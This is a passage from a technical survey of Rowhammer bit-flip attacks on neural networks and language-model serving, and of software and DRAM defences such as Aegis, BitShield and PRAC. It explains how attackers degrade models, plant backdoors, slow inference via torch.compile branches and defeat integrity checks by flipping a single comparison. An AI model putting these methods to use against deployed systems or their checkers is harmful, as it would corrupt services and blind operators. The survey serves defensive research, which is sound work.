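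Gongye and colleagues did not separately test their defence against an adaptive attacker. They do assume an attacker who knows all the weights and can locate a moved bit instantly, but who can flip only about a dozen bits. They put the maximum for ResNet-20 at 68 flips, one for each page of memory. Roy and colleagues have since exceeded that number on real hardware. The monitor's 20 reference images might also fail to reveal a good backdoor, which hardly changes the output for ordinary images.

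### Dummy operations and encoded weights

ObfusBFA, the 2025 design by Yan and colleagues, inserts random dummy operations into the model and the code that runs it. These do not affect the answer, but they shift everything stored after them, so an address the attacker worked out in advance points to something else. The defence uses three programs. The first finds the bits that would do the most damage if flipped, the second chooses random offsets to move them, and the third applies the offsets when the network runs.

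ObfusBFA needs no retraining or training data, and it does not reduce accuracy. Yan and colleagues tested it against six attacks and describe the added time and storage as minimal. They report that it also works against adaptive attackers who flip more bits to compensate but have no access to the transformed model.

Like HammerDodger, ObfusBFA depends on random flips being harmless. Yan and colleagues tested this on program code by reversing each of 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematical library, one at a time. Only 85 of these changes made ResNet-50 less accurate, and another 148 caused a crash or a timeout. For weights, they rely on the experiment in *HammerDodger* that flipped random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-20.

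*DeepNcode*, published by Velčický, Breier and colleagues in 2024, stores quantised weights in a longer, redundant form, rather like ECC in software. It needs no retraining and leaves accuracy unchanged, and the paper reports up to 12.4 times as much protection for 8-bit networks. But the encoded weights take up at least 50% more memory, which is a lot for a large model.

### Random exits from the network

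In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) focus on attacks that force chosen wrong answers but leave the network's overall accuracy intact. They found that binarisation, which makes it harder to ruin a network's accuracy, can make these targeted attacks easier. One backdoor attack needed 206 bit flips in an ordinary network but only 50 in a binarised one to reach a similar success rate.

Aegis attaches a small classifier to each of many hidden layers, so an input can leave the network early. For each input, the program picks three to five exits at random. The input leaves at the first of these where the classifier is confident enough, or at the last one if none is. Without the random choice, more than 75% of inputs to a VGG-16 network left through the same three exits, so an attacker would know where to attack. Picking exits at random spreads the inputs almost evenly over all of them.

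The original weights stay the same, but the operator must train the new classifiers, partly on the outputs of a deliberately damaged copy of the network. This is 3.2 to 8.2 times faster than training the whole network, but it requires training data. In tests on ResNet-32 and VGG-16 with four image datasets, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. The extra classifiers enlarged VGG-16 from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes and more than tripled the small ResNet-32, from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes, but early exits cut the average running time on two small computers by 41% to 54%.

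With 50 bit flips, three targeted attacks succeeded in 52% to 100% of cases on undefended networks and in 0.3% to 36% with Aegis. When the attacks took every exit into account, they succeeded in 10% to 61% of cases. Wang and colleagues also used Rowhammer to flip ten bits on a real computer. The resulting backdoor worked 77.8% of the time without Aegis and 2.0% with it, but they did not adapt this attack to the defence.

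An attacker who succeeds in up to 61% of cases is still dangerous. Wang and colleagues aim only to make attacks harder, and their defence, Aegis, does not alert the operator when one has happened. They argue that integrity checks need a trusted monitoring program, depend on particular platforms and cannot repair damage, but checks that reload a clean copy can repair it.

### An attack that needs no weights

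Random bit flips in a quantised network are harmless on average because so few hit anything important. In the image classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested, 8-bit weights account for up to 99.8% of the parameter bits. An attacker using CoarseHammer, their attack described earlier, needs to know only the network's architecture and can use a flip anywhere in the remaining high-precision numbers.

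In simulations where every chosen bit could flip, CoarseHammer reduced six image classifiers to random guessing in at least 89.8% of runs, with at most 32 flips. It did the same to four language models in at least 81.5% of runs, with at most 64 flips. Changing the weights did not reliably protect the models. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 16.4% over 50 epochs even though the operator kept training it during the attack.

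An attacker who accepts many different bits also has less need of weak memory. If the target numbers contain L bits spread over C pages, and the attacker can choose among m pages of memory in which each cell is weak with probability p, the chance of at least one useful flip is

1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C).

The 94.8% chance given earlier, for 1 gigabyte with one weak cell in 100 million, corresponds to an average of about 1,130 target bits per page. In simulated memory of this quality, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while progressive bit search, DeepHammer and a third attack never succeeded. The memory in the study's real server was far more vulnerable, with about 37 vulnerable bits per million in the part examined, so the physical results provide little evidence of how the attack would perform on better chips.

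Abumandour and colleagues tested CoarseHammer against Aegis on ResNet18, again assuming that every chosen bit could flip. The attack reduced the network to random guessing in every run, after a median of six flips instead of four. Most of the damaged numbers were near the start of the network and affected at least eight of its nine exits. Training the extra classifiers on CoarseHammer's flips raised the median to ten, but 99% of runs still succeeded. Against progressive bit search, Aegis had increased the number of flips needed up to 38-fold. Wang and colleagues designed Aegis mainly against targeted attacks but also expected it to help against attacks on overall accuracy.

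The case against the other designs is an argument without a test, and it is stronger for some than for others:

- NeuroPots checks only the weights attached to its decoys. A flip in a bias would go unnoticed, so the argument looks sound.
- HammerDodger's shuffling doesn't help if any bit in the group will do. However, its monitor looks at outputs, and a network reduced to guessing would give very different scores for the reference images. It would probably reload, though perhaps after some wrong answers had gone out, and the attacker could then try again.
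- ObfusBFA's dummy operations move data within memory. CoarseHammer predicts from the architecture where the framework will put its targets, and random additions to the model might spoil that prediction. Only an experiment could settle this.

### How much the attacker must not know

The table compares the four software designs that have detailed results, along with a hardware design, DNN-Defender, which the next part explains. The software designs run on existing machines, though NeuroPots also needs protected storage for its clean copy.

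| Design | What the operator needs | Accuracy lost | Effect on running time | Warns of an attack? | Result against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroPots, without retraining | Altered weights, sample data | 0.1 to 1.9 points | 1.1% to 9.7% longer | Yes, if a flip hits a decoy | All detected while decoy locations were secret; bypassed if known |
| HammerDodger | Shuffling program, 20 reference images | Almost none with a low reload threshold | 0.8% to 1.4% lower throughput, plus reloads | Yes, if outputs change enough | No separate test |
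| Aegis | Extra classifiers, training data | 0.3 to 2.0 points | 41% to 54% shorter on small computers | No | Targeted attacks succeeded in 10% to 61% of cases |
| ObfusBFA | Dummy operations in model and code | None | Described as minimal | No | Reported to hold when the attacker flips more bits |
| DNN-Defender | New memory functions | None | Slightly longer | No; it aims to prevent flips | About as weak as random flips once 24,000 bits were protected (VGG-11) |

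All four software designs use secret random choices. This is not a flaw in itself, since passwords and encryption keys are secret too, but it matters how long a secret has to last and what happens when it leaks. HammerDodger changes its order every second and Aegis chooses new exits for every input, so old information soon loses its value. NeuroPots keeps the same decoys until the operator builds a new version of the network, so an attacker has much longer to find them.

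Depending on the attacker to search predictably is a more serious weakness, because generating new random numbers does not make the search predictable again. NeuroPots depends on the attacker following gradients, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other kind of attacker. HammerDodger's shuffling and ObfusBFA depend on the attacker targeting particular bits. The CoarseHammer attack does neither. A defence that hashes every stored number does not depend on which bits the attacker prefers.

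### Moving rows inside DRAM

*DNN-Defender*, presented at a design automation conference in 2024, proposes moving the network's most important rows inside the memory before an attacker can flip their bits. One of its four authors, Adnan Siraj Rakin, also helped invent progressive bit search and RADAR.

The design uses RowClone, an earlier technique for copying a row without sending the data to the processor. The memory controller activates the source row, which loads its data into the row buffer, and then immediately activates the destination row, which takes on the same data. This takes about 90 nanoseconds and works between rows in the same sub-array, a section of the chip. DNN-Defender combines several copies into a swap:

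1. The controller copies a randomly chosen row into a reserved row.
2. It copies the target row, which holds important weights, into the random row's old place.
3. It copies the random row's data from the reserved row into the target row's old place.
4. It copies a less important row into the reserved row. This refreshes that row, which then serves as the random row in the next swap.

Each swap after the first therefore needs only three copies, which take about 270 nanoseconds. Copying a row restores its charge and moves it away from the rows the attacker has been activating. The new location doesn't need to be secret, because an attacker who knows it has to start again there and won't reach the number of activations needed to flip a bit if the next swap comes soon enough.

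To decide which rows to protect, the operator runs progressive bit search repeatedly on a copy of the network, each time skipping the bits already found. The operator then protects the rows that hold those bits. This requires sample data but no retraining.

The researchers simulated the circuits with a 45-nanometre design library, without building a chip, and fed the results into models of the memory and the whole computer. They then simulated attacks on 8-bit image classifiers. With the defence set to protect 1,150 vulnerable bits, ResNet-20 kept its full accuracy of 91.71% through 1,150 attempted flips, the number that reduced a fully binarised network to random guessing. The result is less impressive because the defence was set to protect that same number of bits. The test of an attacker who skips the protected bits is more informative. On VGG-11, this attacker needed about six times as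 many additional flips when the defence protected 8,000 bits instead of 2,000. With 24,000 protected bits, the attack did little more damage than random flips would.

### What "no hardware overhead" means

In its abstract, *DNN-Defender* claims to provide protection without hardware overhead. In the paper's comparison with other hardware defences, this means that the design sets aside no memory for counters or tracking tables, while Graphene needs more than 1.6 megabytes of fast memory for them. But the same comparison lists 0.02% of extra chip area for DNN-Defender, and the text mentions that it uses slightly more time and energy. The swap also needs a reserved row, although the paper gives the loss of memory capacity as zero.

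More importantly, the memory has to support the operation. The researchers designed new controller logic and registers and simulated new instructions. The chip area may be small, but the owner of an existing server would need new hardware because a software update cannot add these features.

Weaker memory also reduces what the design can protect, because the controller has less time to finish its swaps. In simulations, the limit was about 55,000 target rows if a flip takes 8,000 activations and 7,000 rows if it takes 1,000. With rows of 8 kilobytes, 7,000 rows hold about 57 megabytes. That is enough for all of ResNet-34 in 8-bit form, but a language model with 3 billion 8-bit weights fills more than 360,000 rows. The operator of such a model would have to choose which rows to protect, and DNN-Defender chooses them with the same gradient search that CoarseHammer avoids.

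### The reply on each side

*DNN-Defender* argues that software defences add training effort or reduce performance. This is mostly true of the five training-based methods in its comparison. Four lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points, while the fifth was more accurate than the original but used a network with 16 times the capacity. However, the comparison includes no integrity check, and neither HammerDodger nor ObfusBFA needs retraining. The objection is a fair criticism of binarisation and, to a lesser extent, Aegis, but not of software defences as a whole. The paper also says that software protection could work alongside its own design.

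Supporters of hardware defences can reply that a prevented flip needs no detection, reload or repeated request. Hardware can also close the gap that CoarseHammer exposes with little overhead. The attack's targets cover an average of 9 to 124 pages in the six image classifiers and 142 to 289 in the four language models, so a controller could add them to its list of protected rows. Software designers can close the same gap by adding the targeted numbers to their checks. No published work has tested either remedy against CoarseHammer.

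Many memory architects would prefer a mechanism that protects every row, whatever it holds. One such mechanism in DNN-Defender's comparison, SHADOW, shuffles rows throughout a section of memory and adds 0.6% to the chip's area. Another, in the newest memory standard, counts each row's activations. Some software can also protect against flips without knowing which bits matter. According to Abumandour and colleagues, the Citadel system keeps different programs' data physically apart with an average memory overhead of 7.2%, and would stop CoarseHammer and any other Rowhammer attack from one program on another.

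## Attacks on program code instead of weights, 2024 to 2026

The program that runs a neural network shares memory with the network's weights, and one flipped bit in an instruction can ruin every answer while all the weights stay correct. Yan and colleagues call this a code-level attack. RADAR, HASHTAG and ModelShield would not detect it, because they check only weights.

### One flip in a shared library

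Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can use a separate library, such as OpenBLAS, for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's computation. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented FrameFlip, an attack that needs to flip only one bit in that library's code. It targets a conditional jump, an instruction that sends the processor to another part of the program if some condition holds. On common processors, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit. Flipping that bit reverses the decision but leaves a valid instruction, so the program usually keeps running.

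Earlier attacks required the attacker to know at least the model's architecture, but FrameFlip requires knowledge only of the software that runs the model. Li and colleagues tested ten combinations of network and dataset, and nine of the 116 branches they examined were among the most damaging in all ten.

| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
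| ImageNet | VGG-16, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 | 71.6% to 76.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | The same three | 92.4% to 95.1% | 0.7% to 1.2% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same three | 92.5% to 93.6% | 9.5% to 10.0% | 10% |
| FMNIST (clothing) | LeNet | 88.9% | 6.5% | 10% |

Accuracy can fall below random guessing because the reversed jump causes the same error every time. The team tested the attack on a desktop processor with an 8-gigabyte DDR4 module. Even simple hammering of the two neighbouring rows worked on this module, so its TRR was weak. The paper gives no success rate. The attack works only on networks that run on a CPU under Linux or a similar system and load OpenBLAS as a shared file. PyTorch can use other libraries, which Li and colleagues expect to have similar weak points but did not test.

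Reloading the model does not repair this damage, because the operating system keeps the damaged copy of the library file in memory and gives it to every program that loads the library until the machine restarts.

Checking the output with a second network doesn't help much either. DeepDyve, an earlier defence, runs a small checking network beside the main one and repeats the computation if their answers differ. Under FrameFlip it had a false-alarm rate of 99.4%, because both networks used the damaged library. Li and colleagues count this as a failure. Repeating the computation with the same library could not produce a correct answer, although an operator would surely notice so many alarms. Li and colleagues also list RADAR and Aegis as ineffective, but they tested only DeepDyve against the attack.

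### How compiling a model exposes new bits

A deep-learning compiler turns a trained model into a program that can run without PyTorch. Two widely used ones are TVM, which Amazon helped to develop, and Meta's Glow. They work roughly as follows:

1. The compiler reads the model as a graph of operations.
2. It simplifies the graph, for example by calculating constant parts in advance and merging a convolution with the ReLU that follows it.
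3. It plans the loops, memory accesses and division of work between threads for a particular processor.
4. It writes machine code for this plan. The weights go into a separate section of the program or a separate file.

In ordinary PyTorch, the Python runtime interprets the network's structure and calls general-purpose routines. A compiler writes the structure directly into the instructions, including how many times each loop runs and where each thread stores its results. These details become bits at fixed positions, and two models with the same architecture can have nearly identical code even if their weights are unrelated.

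Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, searched the code of 16 compiled models by flipping bits one at a time. They counted a bit as vulnerable if flipping it alone reduced a classifier to random guessing, or drastically changed an image generator's output, without causing a crash. The programs had an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits, and about 2% of all the code bits examined were vulnerable. One flip corrupted a test for surplus threads, so every thread skipped its share of a layer. Another made a generator of handwritten digits produce almost only ones and nines.

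Quantisation offered little protection. The 8-bit GoogLeNet and DenseNet121 had at most half as many vulnerable bits as the originals, but the 8-bit ResNet50 had almost twice as many, because quantisation adds code. All three 8-bit models still had more than 10,000.

Chen and colleagues compared sets of three programs with the same architecture but different training data to see whether the vulnerable bits depend on the weights. About half of the vulnerable bits in one program were also vulnerable in the other two, but only about a sixth were for the 8-bit GoogLeNet. An attacker can therefore look for likely targets in a secret model by studying models of the same architecture that they train themselves. When the team simulated an attacker who knew the architecture but had neither the weights nor the training data, about 70% of the bits chosen this way were vulnerable in the victim's program,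 compared with 2% of bits chosen at random.

They then attacked nine of the programs with Rowhammer, five times each, on a Samsung DDR4 module with about eight weak cells per million. The attacks took 1.4 flips on average and never crashed a program. One flip was enough in 71.1% of attacks, and three were enough in 95.6%. Keeping the weights secret did little to protect these models, and hashing the weights would not have protected them at all.

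### BitShield's two checks

The same six researchers designed the first defence for compiled models, *BitShield* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They note that an ordinary checksum test is easy to disable. In their example, one bit flip turns a harmless instruction into one that leaves the function early, so the program never reaches the test. BitShield therefore checks both the code and the model's behaviour. The compiler inserts both checks without retraining the model or changing its weights.

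Before each layer runs, the program computes a checksum of its own code and compares it with the correct value. If they differ, it crashes on purpose. This stops most simple damage early, but a bit flip can still bypass the comparison.

The behavioural check measures how the last layer would have to change to turn the network's answer into a random guess. Let y be the probabilities the network gives to the possible answers, u a list of equal probabilities, and w the last layer's weights. The program calculates

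g = ∂D(u, y)/∂w,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It adds up the absolute values in g to get a single number. The training data show the normal minimum, average and maximum of this number, and an answer passes if its number lies between

minimum − 0.3 × (average − minimum) and maximum + 0.3 × (maximum − average).

For instance, if the three values were 2, 5 and 10, the accepted range would be 1.1 to 11.5. Damaged code or weights tend to push the number out of this range, wherever the flip occurred.

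To protect this check, Chen and colleagues make its arithmetic depend on the code being intact. Suppose the check needs some numbers W. The compiler builds in a step that scrambles them with the correct code checksum c₀, and at run time the program unscrambles them with the checksum c that it has just computed:

(W XOR c₀) XOR c.

This gives W only if c equals c₀. If a flip has changed the code, the check uses wrong numbers and will probably produce an abnormal result. The checksum has no yes-or-no test for an attacker to skip, and skipping the whole calculation also gives an abnormal result. The compiler spreads the scrambling over many instructions, so an attacker would have to change many of them consistently.

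In the paper's design, the user's own program has to compare the final number with the accepted range. That comparison is another branch in memory, outside the code that BitShield protects.

### How well BitShield worked

The team simulated 7,500 attacks on ten compiled models, using published data on weak cells in DDR4. The attackers knew the weights and the defence. An attack succeeded if it reduced the model's accuracy by at least 3% without causing a crash or triggering an alarm. On unprotected models, 98.75% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.49% on protected ones. All 187 successful attacks on protected models were among the 2,500 that targeted weights, and none were among the 5,000 that targeted code.

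The paper's headline mitigation rate of 97.51% includes attacks that BitShield did not detect. BitShield detected 63% of all the attacks. In another 32%, the attacker found no usable bits to flip, and in 2% the damage was too small to count. This is still a strong result, since leaving an attacker without a target also prevents the attack. But memory with more weak cells would offer more targets, and nobody in this study flipped bits physically.

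BitShield increased running time by an average of 2.47%, and by 8.22% in the worst case, a ResNet50 with 1,000 classes, whose last layer is much larger. With the margin of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on ordinary test images in the two models tested for them. However, an operator needs the training data to set the range and has to recompile the model.

The checksum is a weaker point because BitShield uses Adler-32, a fast error-detecting code not designed to withstand deliberate changes. The simulated attackers did not search for combinations of bit flips that leave the checksum unchanged.

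### Run-time compilation for language models

Most large language models run on GPUs, which FrameFlip and the compiled-model attacks did not reach. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reached them indirectly by attacking the machinery behind torch.compile in PyTorch 2.9.1. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, uses torch.compile by default. The GPU does the arithmetic, but code on the CPU decides which compiled version of the model suits a request and sends the work to the GPU. A single bit flip in ordinary main memory can reverse one of those decisions.

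The attack can make the CPU send the wrong work or none at all, in which case the model produces gibberish. It can also stop the CPU from detecting that a suitable compiled version already exists. The CPU then uses a much slower method that still gives the right answer.

Few branches have either effect. The team found 36,861 branches in the relevant code and ranked them separately for each effect. Five of the top 20 for gibberish worked on at least one of four language models, as did ten of the top 20 for slowdown. Five of those ten slowed all four models. None of 20 branches chosen at random worked.

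Wang and colleagues then attacked all four models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters, on a machine with DDR4 memory and no ECC. One physical bit flip multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the correct text, by a factor of 287 to 7.2 million. A different flip left the output text unchanged but raised the time per request from about one second to between 76 and 107. No check of weights or answers can detect this second attack, since both are correct. An operator would notice the delay but could easily blame heavy traffic or a software bug.

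The team also tested two defences for language-model weights, FaR and LM-Fix, on a smaller model. The defences worked against flipped weights but did not meaningfully reduce the effect of a flipped branch. BitShield would not help in its present form, because it protects only the program it is compiled into and does not detect answers that are correct but slow. The attack has not been tested on DDR5 or on memory with ECC.

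### What this means for checks inside a framework

A check like ModelShield would not catch JITterFlip, because the weights it hashes would be intact, and it would release the gibberish output. An attacker could also target the check itself. Changing ModelShield's stored 64-bit hash to match damaged weights takes about 32 exact flips, but reversing the comparison that follows might take only one. How easy that is depends largely on how the programmer writes the comparison. In compiled code it is an ordinary conditional jump, but in plain Python it runs through the interpreter's general-purpose code, and Chen and colleagues describe attacks on that kind of runtime as an open problem with only limited demonstrations.

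Defence designers have been slow to respond to attacks on program code. *BARE-AI* (October 2026), a hardware-monitoring defence, discusses the security of its own monitor but still defines the attack as bit flips in stored weights.

These attacks strengthen the case for redesigning DRAM, since a chip that prevents bit flips protects the libraries and the checker as well as the weights. Designers of software defences have to find every piece of code that can corrupt the network's output. JITterFlip's analysis covers only PyTorch 2.9.1 and would have to be rerun for any other version.

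### Possible remedies and their gaps

Hashing the code as well as the weights is the obvious extension. This should add little overhead for compiled models, whose code took up less than a megabyte in the 2025 survey. Hashing PyTorch and its libraries would take longer because they are much larger, and code generated at run time has no signature to check against until it is generated. Reloading a damaged library from its file may not repair it, because the operating system may return the damaged copy it holds in memory. An attacker could also still corrupt the final hash comparison, unless the designer borrows BitShield's idea and makes the model's answer unusable when the hash is wrong.

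If the checker runs in a separate process, a flip in the model's own program cannot switch it off. But the checker is still in the same DRAM, so an attacker with a second usable flip could disable it. If both processes load the same library, one flip may damage both, as happened to DeepDyve. Building the checker with its own copies of everything it needs would avoid this. The checker also needs permission to read the model's memory, and if it runs only every few seconds, the model can return wrong answers between checks.

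A protected enclave can isolate the checker from other programs, but not every enclave detects flipped bits. According to *Obelix* (2025), Intel's SGX verifies the integrity of its memory, while AMD's SEV relies on encryption. Encryption prevents an attacker from writing a chosen value, but a flip can still corrupt the data. Li and colleagues suggest putting only the library's most vulnerable instructions in an enclave.

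A compiler can harden branches without a special processor by repeating important jumps, so that one bit flip is no longer enough to change the outcome. This requires rebuilding the affected libraries, and an attacker with several well-placed flips could still succeed. Ordinary control-flow protection, which blocks jumps to illegal destinations, would miss these attacks because a reversed branch still leads to a legal one.

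**Checking from another machine** avoids shared memory. The simplest version sends test questions with known answers and times the replies, which should expose gibberish or a hundredfold slowdown but probably not a backdoor. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* proposes a more elaborate system, HammerWatch, which records signs of hammering, protects the record with a security chip called a TPM, and lets a remote computer verify the record. In tests on 20,000 access patterns, it reliably distinguished hammering from normal use. But HammerWatch detects only the attack, not the damage, so it cannot show whether a particular answer is right. It also needs error reports from ECC memory or activation counters in the newest DRAM, and many existing machines have neither.

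## New DRAM protections and attacks on GPU memory, 2024 to 2026

HammerWatch can use the activation counters in per-row activation counting (PRAC), the memory industry's most thorough defence against Rowhammer so far. JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, added PRAC to DDR5 in April 2024, ten years after Kim and colleagues described the fault. Its progress since then is a good test of the claim that hardware changes take years to reach users. Meanwhile, researchers have extended Rowhammer to the memory on graphics cards, where most large networks keep their weights.

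### How PRAC works

TRR typically tracks only 4 to 28 rows in each bank (a section of the chip with thousands of rows), which is the limit that *TRRespass* exploited. PRAC gives every row its own counter, so an attacker has no such limit to exceed. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Loaded Dice*, describe the mechanism, which works as follows:

1. Each row has a few extra cells that store how many times the controller has activated it.
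2. Whenever the controller closes a row, the chip reads the row's count, adds one and writes it back.
3. If a count reaches a set threshold, the chip sends an alert to the controller.
4. The controller may continue with ordinary work for up to 180 nanoseconds. It then sends one, two or four special refresh commands, depending on the configuration. Each command stops all traffic on that memory channel for 350 nanoseconds while the chip refreshes the rows at risk.

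An attacker can keep hammering during the 180 nanoseconds, but activations in the same bank must be at least 52 nanoseconds apart, so there is time for about four activations. A designer can set the threshold low enough to allow for them.

Google, which helped define PRAC, writes in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* that TRR and ECC both depend on chance but contain too little randomness to stop an attacker who has learned how they work. PRAC counts activations exactly, so such an attacker has nothing to predict. Woo and colleagues report that PRAC designs can strongly protect even chips in which a bit flips after fewer than 100 activations, far fewer than for any chip in the 2020 survey.

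PRAC still relies on the manufacturer to choose a safe threshold, because a cell that fails before the alert would still lose its data. The counters also record how often a row opens but not how long it stays open, so they don't measure the long open times that cause RowPress. DDR5 does include an optional test mode that lets outsiders check whether the counters work. *Rowhammer: Whose Issue to Mitigate?*, an article for Intel by Cojocar and Leong (2026), contrasts this with older protections that nobody outside the manufacturer could easily validate.

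### What the counters cost

With PRAC, closing a row takes 36 nanoseconds instead of 16 because a counter has to be updated. If a program needs data from a different row in the same bank, the controller has to close the old row, open the new one and fetch the data. The last two steps take 16 nanoseconds each, so the total rises from 48 to 68 nanoseconds, or by 42%. A program that mostly reads from rows that are already open hardly slows down.

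Estimates of PRAC's overall slowdown vary widely. One simulation gave an average of 9.7%, but Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware*, found that the simulator included the intervals PRAC lengthens and ignored those it shortens. Correcting this mistake reduced the average to 5.8%. The team then set the memory of a real Intel desktop to PRAC's timings and ran 23 standard processor benchmarks, which slowed down by 1.06% on average and 3.28% at most. Samsung employs two of the eight authors and helped to fund the study, but anyone with a similar computer can repeat the test.

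Woo and colleagues later simulated an average slowdown of 14%. Memory speed explains much of the difference from the test on a real desktop. In the simulations, PRAC slowed programs by 2.2% at 3,200 million transfers per second and by 14% at 8,000, because the nanoseconds it adds stay the same while everything else gets faster. The desktop's memory ran at 4,800. PRAC therefore seems to cause little slowdown on ordinary memory today, but the slowdown may grow as memory gets faster. The desktop test also used general processor benchmarks rather than neural networks, and it left out the pauses that alerts cause, which are rare in normal use at a threshold of 1,024.

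Alerts can slow memory severely when thresholds are very low or when someone triggers them on purpose. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) estimates a slowdown of less than 13% for current chips, but up to 94% for future chips whose bits flip much more easily. It also describes an access pattern that triggers enough alerts to take up to 94% of the memory's throughput. An attacker could use this pattern to stall a neural network, but not to change its answers.

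The pauses can also leak information. Because an alert stops a whole memory channel, one program can detect when another has activated a row often enough to trigger it. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) uses these delays to recover secret keys from vulnerable implementations of AES, a common encryption method. It proposes performing the extra refreshes on a fixed schedule, so that the timing of the pauses doesn't depend on what programs are doing. This reduces performance by 3.4% at a threshold of 1,024.

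Chip size may matter more to manufacturers than speed. Woo and colleagues cite an early Samsung estimate that the counters and their circuits would enlarge the core of a DRAM chip by about 9%. This is a serious obstacle because memory buyers are very sensitive to price. The Chronus design keeps the counters in a separate part of the chip to avoid most of the slowdown, but according to *CnC-PRAC* (2025), it can use over 10% more energy.

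Woo and colleagues propose a cheaper design, PrISM, which uses PRAC's alerts but has no counter for each row. The chip divides activations into windows of 72, picks seven at random from each and remembers the rows for 41 windows. If a row appears in every window, the chance that it is somewhere in this history is

1 − (1 − 7/72)^41 ≈ 98%.

When the chip picks a row that is already in the history, it schedules an extra refresh for that row's neighbours. Ordinary programs rarely cause such a match, so the simulated slowdown was 0.2% for chips in which bits flip after 500 activations of each neighbouring row. PrISM needs 625 bytes of extra storage per bank. It supports the memory architects' view that sound protection can have low overhead, but it too requires new chips.

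### From the first failures to products on sale

Cojocar and Leong date the first Rowhammer failures at Intel to 2012. Manufacturers spent much of the following decade on TRR, while academics designed alternatives. *SoK*, a survey of this research by Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025), counts 48 proposed hardware defences. *Panopticon* (2021) proposed a counter for every row inside the memory chip. PRAC, which also uses per-row counters, entered the DDR5 standard about three years later. Independent simulations of PRAC's overhead and security began to appear in mid-2024.

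The DDR5 standard makes PRAC optional. PRAC also works only if the memory controller can respond to alerts and use the new timings, so both memory and processor manufacturers have to support it. Intel's *Rowhammer and the Responsibility of Platform Leadership* (2026) points out that no maker of processors or computers fully controls the DRAM in which the fault occurs. When Google announced a new attack on DDR5 in 2025, it noted that current DDR5 systems did not support PRAC. Woo and colleagues still considered PRAC's commercial adoption uncertain in May 2026.

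PRAC may reach customers sooner in LPDDR6, the next generation of low-power memory. An announcement reproduced by Power Systems Design lists PRAC among the security features of the LPDDR6 standard, which was published in July 2025 (JEDEC, 2026). SK hynix showed an LPDDR6 chip in January 2026. By March it had completed a development certification and planned to ship the chip in the second half of the year, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Develops 1c LPDDR6 DRAM with 33% Speed Gain* (2026). The Chinese manufacturer CXMT began mass production of its own version in August, with the first batch going to Xiaomi for a folding phone, according to Li's *CXMT starts LPDDR6 mass production for Xiaomi 18 Fold, claiming global first* (2026).

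It is unclear whether these phones will have PRAC switched on. Features in a memory standard can go unused. The DDR5 standard includes refresh management, in which the controller gives the chip extra time to protect rows at risk, but *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that the DDR5 memory in use relied on better TRR instead. PRAC will probably reach servers later than phones. In April 2026, JEDEC was still planning to extend LPDDR6 to data centres, and Woo and colleagues expect PRAC to spread more widely with DDR6, where it may become compulsory.

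| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the public description of Rowhammer to PRAC in the DDR5 standard | 2014 to April 2024 | About 10 years |
| From *Panopticon* to PRAC in the DDR5 standard | 2021 to April 2024 | About 3 years |
| From the DDR5 standard to DDR5 machines with PRAC | April 2024 onwards | More than 2 years, with adoption still uncertain |
| From the LPDDR6 standard to mass production | July 2025 to August 2026 | 13 months |

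The claim that hardware is slow therefore holds for anyone who needs protection on DDR5 machines now. But much of the first ten years went into a remedy that manufacturers wrongly believed was sufficient, and a new generation of memory can reach production quickly once its standard is ready, as LPDDR6 did in 13 months.

Software defences have also spread slowly. Five years after ModelShield, PyTorch still has no built-in equivalent. The main advantage of software defences is that an operator can install them without waiting for a memory manufacturer, a processor manufacturer and a standards body to agree.

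### How long DDR5 held out

The DDR5 modules now in service rely on improved TRR and on-die ECC, which corrects some errors inside the memory chip. These protections seemed to work well at first. ZenHammer, a 2024 attack on computers with AMD processors, flipped bits in only one of the ten DDR5 modules tested.

Phoenix, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in September 2025, was far more effective. Marazzi and colleagues analysed the new TRR and found far fewer blind spots than in the DDR4 versions. These were spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack had to stay synchronised with the memory's refreshes for a long time. Phoenix does this by correcting its timing when it drifts. According to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, it worked on 15 SK Hynix modules and could gain root access in less than two minutes. The researchers told The Hacker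 News (2025) that on-die ECC did not stop it.

The two results are not directly comparable. As Tom's Hardware notes, all 15 modules Phoenix tested came from one manufacturer, dated from 2021 to 2024 and ran on a single AMD platform. Phoenix therefore provides no evidence about DDR5 from Samsung or Micron, but it shows that ZenHammer's low success rate was a poor measure of the memory's safety. The modules had resisted the attacks known in 2024, much as DDR4 modules with TRR had resisted every standard attack until *TRRespass*.

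### The first attacks on graphics cards

Manufacturers solder a graphics card's memory to its board, so an owner who wants safer memory has to replace the whole card. GPUHammer, the 2025 attack by Lin and colleagues, produced eight bit flips in four banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The flips were enough to cut one image classifier's accuracy from 80% to under 1%.

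NVIDIA responded in July 2025 with a security notice that recommended ECC. In the notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA pointed out that the GPUHammer researchers had found ECC effective. The A6000 already supported ECC, so owners only had to switch it on.

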